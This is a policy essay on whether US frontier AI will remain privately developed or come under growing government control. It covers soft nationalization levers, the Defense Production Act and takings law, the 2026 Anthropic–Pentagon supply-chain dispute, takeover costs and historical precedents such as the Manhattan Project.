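Public opinion is a bigger problem for the industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that voters also passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centers. It also cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned US data center capacity. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, cautions that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

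Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks the defeat might even lead Trump to sign it. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) is more cautious and predicts hearings and subpoenas first. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats disagree about whether to license AI companies, tax them, make them liable for harm or give them bank-style federal charters. Trump can also veto a bill. Hashim's highest estimates, 56 Democratic senators and 261 representatives, are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

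Regulation is more likely than it was before the election, but a government takeover probably isn't. Everything on the National Law Review's list leaves private companies building the models. A national project would need money from Congress, and Democrats who have just campaigned against Trump and the technology industry are unlikely to give him trillions of dollars and command of AGI. Investors don't seem to expect a takeover. Analysts interviewed for *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) said that AI capital spending would probably stay robust in 2027.

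### Whether it should stay private

Adam Thierer argues that people should resist government control of AI whether or not it is likely. He makes the case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which the R Street Institute published in June 2026, soon after Sanders announced his plan. Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalization, which by his definition covers only public equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He thinks both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competition and experiment.

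His main argument is that competition reveals which designs and business models work. Nobody knows this in advance, so many companies try different ones and the failures close. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and they would choose for political reasons. He also thinks government ownership could threaten free speech and the country's ability to compete. He would rather address the problems that worry supporters of public ownership through broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

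The argument works best for ordinary AI products, where a bad idea mostly costs its investors money. It is weaker at the frontier, where a failed experiment can hurt people who never agreed to it, as happened to Hugging Face. The frontier also has less competition to protect, if Sacks is right that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly. Thierer's alternative could also be demanding, because a general rule can still require a company to get approval before it releases a model.

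In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits. The two sides disagree about whether the public should own shares, and neither side's case depends on a national AGI project.

None of this makes private development more likely. Thierer wrote because he worried that it might end, having seen proposals for state ownership from progressives, populists, national security hawks and AI companies themselves.

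### Perhaps nothing has frightened the state enough

Private companies have built every frontier model so far. Tabarrok would explain this by saying that governments can get what they need as customers. That fits the years up to 2026, but so does the possibility that AI hasn't alarmed governments enough yet. In that case, private development so far is little evidence of what they will do once it has.

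There is some support for the view that governments make major changes only after a crisis. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) observes that states keep formidable powers over AI companies, even though a few of those companies decide what to build and when to release it. He argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency was created after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. National governments, which he does not discuss here, often behave the same way. Thierer notes that calls for nationalization followed the launch of ChatGPT, and returned after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release.

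To tell which of the two explanations is right, we need to see what a government does once it is clearly alarmed. More years of private development under calm officials would fit both. We would also need to judge the alarm separately from the response, for example by what intelligence agencies tell Congress or by emergency requests for money. Otherwise anyone who expects a government takeover can explain each year without one by saying officials weren't frightened enough.

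Tabarrok's explanation would be tested if the president and the intelligence agencies said publicly that a model threatened the country's survival. It would look right if the government responded by buying access, tightening security and requiring approval before release, but let companies keep choosing what to train. If the government instead merged the laboratories, took control of their chips or decided the purpose of the next training run, that would mean private development had lasted only because nobody in power had been scared.

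A less dramatic sign would be who can buy the best model. If AGI is like electricity, the army and ordinary businesses can use the same model, and only the army's additions need to be secret. If it is like the atomic bomb, the government will keep the best model off the market permanently. The June 2026 restriction came closest to this, but it was temporary. It is weak evidence for Tabarrok's view because we don't know how frightened the officials were.

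Timing could make the test unreliable. Some of Tabarrok's readers suggested that governments might react only after the knowledge and chips needed for AGI had spread too widely to control. Development would then stay private even though the state badly wanted to take it over. Another reader thought officials could still act at the last moment by quietly proposing to work with a company. The company could then look private to outsiders for some time after the government had started making the company's decisions.

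## The case that state control will grow by degrees

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in 2024 that the US government could gain a great deal of control over frontier AI without running it. They expect this "soft nationalization" to happen one measure at a time as the government's fears about national security grow, while the companies stay privately owned.

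### Why not a single project?

Cheng and Katzke agree with Aschenbrenner that American companies lead the field and that advanced AI will affect the balance of power through autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. For decades the US government has treated any challenge to its military and technological lead as an unacceptable threat, so they expect it to want a growing say over who gets the best models and what people do with them. They don't expect it to slow AI development down unless China agrees to do the same.

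But they think the government is unlikely to merge the companies into one state project. Officials would worry about losing the competition and variety of approaches that helped put the United States ahead. The laboratories are also hard to separate from the companies around them. Google plans its business around its models, so taking only its laboratory would damage the rest of a company worth more than $1 trillion, and shareholders would fight it. Most importantly, the government may be able to get what it wants through rules on security, customers and chips without owning anything, which would make total nationalization a last resort.

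That last reason matters most, because the others only show that a takeover would be expensive, and a frightened government might pay. One reader similarly objected that Cheng and Katzke were treating AI as a normal technology, and that a government that really believed in superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. Cheng and Katzke replied that ownership and control differ, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as over weapons, hacking and China's access to the technology, and could leave civilian uses mostly alone. This is plausible if the state can separate military uses from civilian ones, which is hard when the same model serves both.

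Cheng and Katzke offer this as a description and say they aren't advocating a national security approach to AI or any of the measures they list. They want people who work on AI safety to have a realistic picture of the government they will be dealing with, and they warn against planning for a single scenario. Someone can accept the forecast and still dislike its consequences, such as companies putting military work first.

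### What the government could do

Cheng and Katzke list 13 sets of policy levers, each ranging from ordinary regulation to nearly full control. The table sorts the main ones by what the state would gain.

| What the state gains | Light | Heavier | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Reports on large training runs, chips and incidents | Early access to models; inspections | Resident officials in every laboratory; compulsory sharing of research |
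| Security | Cybersecurity rules and audits | Security clearances; travel limits for key researchers | Classified research; state employment of key staff |
| Influence over use | Reports on customers and misuse | Identity checks on customers; licenses for certain uses | A government agency as the only distributor |
| Influence over development | Contracts and joint research | Approval of large training runs; caps on compute | State allocation of compute; research bans; a merger of laboratories into a federal agency |
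| Ownership | A minority stake | A "golden share" with a veto; seats on the board | Majority ownership; full purchase |

Information is the easiest thing for a government to get. A developer already has its own test results, so reporting them takes little work, though the results could leak. The government has to hire people who can interpret them. Reporting rules are also easy to undo. The Cairo Review notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results, whereas the June 2026 order made early access voluntary. But officials who have read an alarming report will still know what it said after the rule lapses.

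Security has greater drawbacks, mainly slower work and the loss of staff. Researchers who work on machines cut off from the internet share less and work more slowly, and strict vetting would exclude many of the foreign-born staff on whom the laboratories depend. Researchers who move abroad because of a vetting rule may not return if the government later drops it. Delaying security measures can also do irreversible harm, because later improvements can't protect a model that spies have already copied. In the most extreme case, the state could force key researchers to work for it, which Cheng and Katzke describe as conscription and without precedent.

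Limits on use cost companies revenue. A ban on one dangerous use might cost very little, but an agency that distributed all advanced models would decide who every company's customers were. Such limits can end quickly, as the temporary restriction on Fable 5 did, but customers may take longer to come back. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington can cut off access to American models at its discretion, foreign governments and businesses have more reason to adopt open Chinese ones.

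The state might start to lead once it has influence over development. A company can turn down a contract, and contracts expire, although a company that earns most of its money from the army can't easily refuse the next one. If the government has to approve training runs, developers pay for chips that sit idle while they wait. Controlling the chips gives the government more power, because no company, whoever owns it, can train a frontier model without compute. Merging the laboratories into a federal agency would be the hardest step to reverse, because by the time a later government wanted to undo it, the customers would have gone elsewhere and the original teams would have broken up.

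The price of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives. A 10% stake in Anthropic would cost about $200 billion at the $2 trillion valuation it reached on its first day of trading, yet it wouldn't let the government direct the company. A golden share, which carries a veto over major decisions, can cost almost nothing and gives the state more say. The US government got one in U.S. Steel in 2025, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The state can also take income without owning shares. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that sends the Treasury part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China. A government can sell its shares whenever it likes, but it may have come to rely on the income.

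### From reports to orders

The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will first seek information about what companies are doing, then require permission for some training runs and releases, and then integrate the laboratories into defense and intelligence work. The government would consider seizure only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. With Cheng and Katzke's levers added, the sequence might go as follows.

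Congress makes today's voluntary testing compulsory, and officials move into the leading laboratories. They find that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. The officials would now share the blame for a bad release, which would previously have fallen on the company alone, so they ask for the power to block releases. Congress gives them a veto and limits the most dangerous models to a list of approved users.

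The armed forces adopt one of these models and come to depend on it. They want a guaranteed supply, so the government orders a secret version, reserves chips for it and requires security clearances for the engineers. Cheng and Katzke imagine something like this in late 2029, after American intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. In their scenario the government also puts its representatives on the companies' boards and requires permits for advanced chips. The companies still have private shareholders, but the state decides much of what they build.

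In their most extreme scenario, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI technique turns out to be able to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the startup, puts all its staff on the state payroll and bans private research into the technique. Even then, it takes over only one company and leaves the rest of the AI industry private.

Although officials have a reason to go further at every step, a step can also solve the problem that prompted it. If inspectors and a veto over releases keep dangerous models off the market, the government has less reason to seek a seat on the company's board. China offers some support for this. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to seize its AI companies because it already has so many ways to steer them, including party channels, security reviews, model registration and state purchases of compute. Strong powers over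 a company also don't automatically turn it into a weapons project. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work, whereas American ones supply the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

The gradual forecast also depends on fairly slow AI progress. Cheng and Katzke wrote that government involvement would probably grow over two to five years, because officials are less worried than AI researchers and would need time to catch up. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, officials would have months. A government that discovered that AI was automating AI research could hardly spend two years on reporting rules, and might go straight to the strongest forms of control.

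### An unofficial visit

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), thinks governments also have options less formal than any on Cheng and Katzke's list. In 2025 he imagined a couple of officials visiting each leading laboratory and explaining that their bosses would just like to follow its progress toward AGI. The officials say the arrangement is unofficial and they hope to keep it that way, since nobody wants the fuss of involving Congress or the president. As AGI gets closer, they ask for more, until the government is ready to take partial or complete control by law.

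This could work because the company knows what the officials could do if it refused. Herd thinks existing laws on exporting military technology are broad enough to make a court fight unwise. He isn't a lawyer, and he relied partly on chatbots for his summary of the law, so his essay is weak evidence of how a court would rule. But his argument holds as long as company leaders fear the fight. The president wouldn't need to care about AGI either, because Herd expects national security staff to see its importance before elected politicians do, and they could start making visits on their own.

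Some evidence suggests that companies already behave this way. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe officials expect early access to their models and constant consultation around major launches, although no rule requires either. Outside AI, President Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign in August 2025, and CBS News reports that within days the company agreed to give the government a 10% stake.

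Other companies have refused. In July 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted 51% of Pure Lithium, a battery startup, according to the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*. The company offered 9.9% and turned the department down when it wouldn't accept less than it had asked for. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms that year, and the order to stop using Claude didn't end its government work. By June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Cairo Review.

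Much seems to depend on what a company would lose by refusing. Intel stood to receive billions of dollars in federal money, while Pure Lithium was already talking to other possible partners. Frontier developers are somewhere in between. They have plenty of private money and customers, but the Cairo Review points out that they need the government's help with chips, power and permits.

Informal influence takes the government almost no money or effort, and officials can drop it at any time. Outsiders also find it the hardest kind of control to check. A court can't easily review a request that nobody wrote down. If a company delays a model after a phone call from Washington, the public may think the company was being careful.

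Herd also thought that people who worry about AI had neglected the question of whether governments would take control of AGI. He had met people in the field who were certain that the government wouldn't act in time, and others who were certain that it would. They disagreed just as much about whether control would be good. Herd himself was unsure. Fewer projects would mean fewer chances of an accident or misuse, but governments might race each other harder and put AGI in dangerous hands. He wanted people to work out whether government control was worth hastening before they decided whether to campaign for it.

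The neglect is less obvious now that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Sanders's bill have put state control of AI in the news. But the public debate is mostly about whether the government should seize AI companies or take shares in them, and little of it concerns the influence Herd describes.

### Shareholder, customer and regulator

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks governments are unlikely to seize OpenAI or Anthropic, but that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies and companies' dependence on government orders. He concludes that, by that standard, the nationalization of AI has already begun, in America and elsewhere. India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, one of the country's leading AI companies, in return for public support. The Gulf states are building AI with money from their sovereign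 wealth funds.

AI companies may welcome a small state stake, which Kalash calls political insurance. He suggests that giving the state 1% to 5% could cost a company less than punitive regulation, an antitrust case or a forced breakup. It would also let the company tell a suspicious public that the profits aren't only for founders and investors.

A government that gains when a company's shares rise has a reason not to investigate the company, and it can also help the company by buying from it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that this is like a referee having a personal stake in the teams. He counts 41 companies in which the government has acquired stakes during Trump's second term, and says it did so without Congress's approval.

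Kalash proposes several safeguards:

- A separate public fund holds the shares, so that no ministry that regulates or buys AI owns any.
- The fund has capped voting rights or none. It stays off the board, or appoints independent trustees who may consider only its financial interests.
- The company gets no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety law, and has to compete for government contracts.
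- The government gets no special power over what the models say.
- If the company fails, the state doesn't automatically rescue it. The state negotiates other protection in advance, such as continued service for public agencies and a copy of the safety documentation in the hands of a third party.

The promise not to rescue a company is the hardest to believe. If hospitals and the army relied on a failing company's models, the government would probably rescue it despite the promise. The other safeguards would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would also remove most of the control, since a fund without votes can't tell OpenAI what to train. So the kind of stake Kalash recommends is barely a step toward government-led development, even though he counts equity stakes as the beginning of nationalization. It could become a larger step if a later government removed the limits, which would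 be easier than buying the shares from scratch. Congress therefore has a good reason to write the limits into law rather than leave them to a deal between the White House and a company.

### How the forecast could turn out wrong

Kalash counts subsidies and chip allocation as nationalization, which goes well beyond the stakes and profit-sharing that Thierer of the R Street Institute had in mind. The Cairo Review says soft nationalization is "already underway". Its evidence includes reporting rules, government purchases and the improvised restriction on Fable 5.

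One of Cheng and Katzke's readers thought their term was too broad. Most American industries are heavily regulated, and many sell to the government, but few people would call them nationalized. The reply conceded that many of the levers, used alone, don't fit the term.

If every state action counts as soft nationalization, no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. Any new rule or contract would confirm it, a year without either would count as a pause, and a complete takeover would count as the most forceful of these actions.

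A testable forecast of growing state control needs a narrower definition of control and a date. The definition could cover five decisions that frontier developers make: whether to start a large training run, whether to release a model, who may use it, who may work on it, and how to use their chips. A government power over these decisions would count only if it applied specifically to frontier AI and the company would face a penalty for ignoring it. Voluntary testing, ordinary contracts and government shareholdings without special rights wouldn't count.

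The forecast could then be that by the end of 2030 the US government will have lasting power over at least three of these decisions at most of the leading American developers, gained in separate steps over more than a year. Private investors will still own most of each company, and the companies will still choose what to train, except in work that the government pays for. Other numbers would work too, if people agree on them in advance.

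The forecast would be wrong, and Tabarrok closer to right, if companies in 2030 still decided for themselves whether to release their models and whom to hire. The strongest evidence against it would be a serious attack by an AI system, followed by hearings in Congress but no new law. Repeated reversals would also count against it. The government moved from compulsory sharing of test results in 2023 to voluntary access in 2026, and a few more reductions like that would suggest that control rises and falls depending on who is president.

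The prediction of gradual control would be wrong, and Aschenbrenner's view closer to right, if the government merged the laboratories or started choosing what they train within months of a crisis, without trying licenses or inspections first. It would also be wrong if the government bought most of the shares in several leading developers. If the government reached the same level of control more slowly, Cheng and Katzke would be right that control grows by degrees, but wrong that the government can nearly always get what it needs without taking over.

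The informal influence Herd describes is hard to measure, because anyone can claim that it is happening in secret. The fairest rule is probably to count only documented cases in which a developer reversed an announced decision after officials intervened. If executives refused officials' requests and faced no consequences, that would be evidence against his view.

By this standard, soft nationalization has made less progress than the Cairo Review suggests. The government's restriction on who could use Fable 5 was a real use of power, but it was temporary. None of the investments CBS News lists is in a frontier AI developer. The June order gives officials no veto over releases. The approval law that Hashim expects in early 2027 would be the first of these measures to give the government lasting power.

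## Whether a takeover is possible: law, cost and precedent

A government that wanted to take over frontier AI would need legal authority, money, and people willing to do the work. American law already gives the president a lot of power over companies for national defense, but it doesn't let him simply take ownership of OpenAI or Anthropic. Congress could pass a law that did.

### Orders and allocations

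The president's strongest powers to compel companies come from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how they work. The simplest is the priority order, which requires a company to serve the government before its other customers. Anthropic would have to serve the army first, but it would supply the same Claude that its other customers get. The government uses priority orders routinely, including for software.

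Title I of the Act also lets the president require a company to accept a contract. It lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. The government has rarely used that power since, so nobody knows how broadly the courts would let a president apply it.

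*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) says the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced AI chips would probably meet both tests. The president could then order Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to reserve their chips for a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* says this might amount to a ban on private frontier training, since no one outside the project would have enough computing power. It adds that experts dispute whether a president could do this, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

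It is less clear whether the Act can make a company build something new. Some federal agencies think it can, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have said so plainly. The current regulations let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has also become skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague statutes. So the government has a strong legal case for ordering more of the existing Claude, but a weak one for ordering Anthropic to train a new model for weapons.

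The Defense Production Act can't transfer ownership. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Recent presidents have mostly used the Act to hand out money. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that Trump invoked it in October 2026 to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production.

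Most of the Act is temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves its expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending bill. That bill became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times but let it lapse as recently as October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't sign new priority contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably place new orders under some existing ones.

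A House bill, approved 41–0 in committee, would renew the Act until 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president can declare a national emergency on his own, so this limit would be weaker than it sounds. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would matter more for AI, because it would stop the president from controlling the civilian market for any material for more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. A project that depended on commandeered chips would then have about 18 months to finish.

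### Paying for what the state takes

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government can take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation, which courts normally set at the fair market value on the day of the taking. This rule requires the government to pay for a takeover but doesn't forbid one. The owner can usually sue for the money afterwards, so a dispute over the price need not delay the takeover.

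The government also has to pay when it takes a business temporarily. The Army ran a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War and then returned it to its owners. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owners could claim for the customers they had lost in the meantime, as well as rent for the building. An AI company whose customers left during a two-year takeover could make the same claim, for an enormous sum.

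But people who only have a contract with the owner may get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. Omnia had a contract to buy some of that steel at a good price and sued for its loss. The Supreme Court ruled against it because the government had taken the steel, not the contract.

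This matters for AI because most developers rent their chips. If the government commandeered Amazon's data centers, Amazon could demand payment, but a laboratory renting space in them might have no claim. Taking the chips could therefore be the cheapest way to stop a private laboratory from training models.

### The steel mills

Even if the government compensates the owners, whoever orders a taking must have the legal authority to do so. In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike was about to close the country's steel mills, so President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take them over and keep them running. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three, less than two months after his order. The majority held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and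 that Truman had it from neither.

Lawyers rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he goes against its will. Truman's position was weak because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. A president who seized OpenAI by executive order today would have a similar problem, since Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953 and hasn't replaced it.

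One seizure law from that period survives. Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses to fill the order, the president can take possession of its plant and run it, but must pay fair compensation, and the owners keep their title. The section covers "articles or materials", which clearly includes artillery shells, but a court might not accept that it includes a model running in a data center.

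### Secrecy

The government can also keep some private knowledge secret. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an inventor not to disclose the contents of a patent application if a defense agency asks. An inventor who discloses them anyway can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Several thousand of these orders are in force. But a company can avoid them by never applying for a patent, and AI companies can protect their weights as trade secrets.

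The Atomic Energy Act is stricter because it makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Act could apply to a model that outputs nuclear weapon designs, but it doesn't apply to AI training in general. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research secret in the same way.

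| Power | Compel a contract? | Redirect computing power? | Stop private training? | Transfer ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Yes for existing products; doubtful for new ones | Probably, but almost untested | Only by taking the chips | No |
| Military Selective Service Act, section 18 | Yes, for military goods | Doubtful | Doubtful | No; temporary possession only |
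| President acting without a statute | No | No | No | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | No | No | No |
| Atomic Energy Act | No | No | Only for work that involves nuclear secrets | No |
| New act of Congress, with compensation | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute over military use of Claude nearly led to a court case over the Defense Production Act. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, had used Claude since March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it began to insist that it be allowed "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on Anthropic's court filing. Anthropic dropped its other restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

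On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if he did not accept the department's terms within three days. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth's threat could have meant two things. If he wanted the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, the government could argue that it was ordering an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that it had not sold unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government, but that neither argument is certain to win.

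If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing, he was asking for something much closer to a new product. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused to order it. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the government would have a better case against Anthropic. But it would also face the argument, which no court has settled, that training a model is a form of expression protected by the First Amendment.

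Hegseth didn't carry out the threat. On February 27 he and Trump announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also barred contractors from using them in department work, as explained in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Within about a week, the government had gone from threatening to make Anthropic supply Claude, which it considered essential, to treating Claude as too dangerous to use.

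Because the department relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation under the first statute was "illegal and baseless", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. That statute covers sabotage by an adversary, and Lin found that it didn't apply to a company openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and hadn't given the company a chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

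On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second statute, a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter.

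The department had reason to worry that its software might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, said the department could fear that a critical defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But the department could have dealt with this by buying from another supplier, which everyone in the case agreed it was entitled to do. The designation went further by also restricting what other companies could use.

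Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. If the majority's reading survives, the government can punish a company that refuses its terms, without having to prove that the Defense Production Act applies.

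Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

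No court has therefore decided whether the government can compel an AI company to supply a model on its terms. The dispute mostly tested the government's power as a customer, which proved limited. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February. Nine months later, investors valued it at about $2 trillion. In an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges noted Amodei's earlier statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected.

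### What it would cost

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or about $37 billion today after adjusting for the rise in consumer prices since 1945. According to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the administration has requested $1.45 trillion for defense in fiscal year 2027, with $1.1 trillion in ordinary appropriations and $350 billion that Congress would have to pass separately. Congress may approve less than the full request.

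Buying all of Anthropic at the value it reached on its first day of trading would cost the government about $2 trillion. The table also includes OpenAI, assuming it would cost 50% to 100% as much as Anthropic. It leaves out Google and Meta, which do much besides AI.

Computing power is harder to price. If Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion run for five to ten years, they come to roughly $90 billion to $180 billion a year. The four largest spenders planned to invest roughly $730 billion in 2026, which is a very high upper limit on the cost of a year's new computing power.

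| What the state does | Rough cost | Compared with the 2027 defense request | Compared with the Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys all of Anthropic and OpenAI | $3–4 trillion | 2 to 3 times | 80 to 110 times |
| Buys all of Anthropic | $2 trillion | 1.4 times | 54 times |
| Buys half the shares of both | $1.5–2 trillion | 1 to 1.4 times | 40 to 54 times |
| Pays for everything the four largest spenders invest in a year | $730 billion | Half | 20 times |
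| Pays for Anthropic's computing power for a year | $90–180 billion | 6% to 12% | 2 to 5 times |

Adjusting only for inflation understates the size of the Manhattan Project. In its peak year it used about 0.4% of US GDP, which would be roughly $125 billion today. A government spending that much could pay for one leading developer's computing power, but it couldn't come close to buying the company.

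Buying half the shares would also be poor value. The government could spend $1 trillion on ordinary shares and still be unable to decide what Anthropic trains, because of the founders' special share. It would need the founders' agreement or a law removing their voting rights. A court would then have to price those rights, which nobody has ever sold.

A purchase differs from ordinary spending because the government would own something valuable afterwards. It could pay in bonds and keep Anthropic's revenue, which was about $68 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. But it would also take on the company's commitments, and it could lose much of the value it had bought if researchers left. Those who became rich when Anthropic sold shares to the public don't need a government job. Most federal salaries stop at around $200,000 a year, so a national project would probably have to hire its staff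 through contractors, as the nuclear weapons laboratories do.

The price would be much lower if a company were about to collapse. In September 2008 the US government got a stake of almost 80% in the insurer AIG in return for an $85 billion emergency loan, and AIG's owners had little choice but to accept. A large AI developer that couldn't pay for its chips might sell control just as cheaply.

Commandeering computing power is the cheapest option while the companies are healthy, but the government would still need money from Congress to pay for what it used. The administration's 2027 budget request includes about $30.4 billion for all activities under the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most of the listed items are things such as chemicals, minerals and munitions. Even if Congress approved the full amount and the government spent it all on chips,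 the money would cover between a sixth and a third of Anthropic's computing costs for one year.

### The bomb, the railroads and the satellites

History offers examples of all three approaches: a state project, a temporary seizure and a partnership.

| | What triggered it | How long it lasted | What happened to private owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first | 1942 to 1946, followed by a state monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954 | Companies worked under contract; the Army bought out landowners |
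| Federal control of the railroads | Wartime congestion that the companies couldn't clear | December 1917 to March 1920 | They kept their shares, received a guaranteed payment and got the railroads back |
| Comsat | The space race, and worry that AT&T would dominate satellite communications | Congress created it in 1962; Lockheed Martin bought it in 2000 | They invested voluntarily |

The Manhattan Project had almost no private nuclear industry to take over. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and ran plants that belonged to the government. DuPont asked for a fee of one dollar on top of its costs, and left in 1946. The private owners who lost most were farming families at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. The Army bought their land and gave many of them only a few weeks to leave. Congress created the state monopoly later, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946,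 and allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954.

An AI project would start from the opposite position, because companies already have the laboratories, the customers and most of the expertise. Even so, American officials compare AI to the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites his remark and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

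Gibbons points out that nuclear weapons and frontier AI do harm in different ways. A president who orders a nuclear strike could kill millions of people within half an hour. If a chief executive releases a dangerous model, the harm comes later, when some members of the public misuse it. This difference weakens the case for copying the Manhattan Project, which made atomic bombs for the US government, not for general use.

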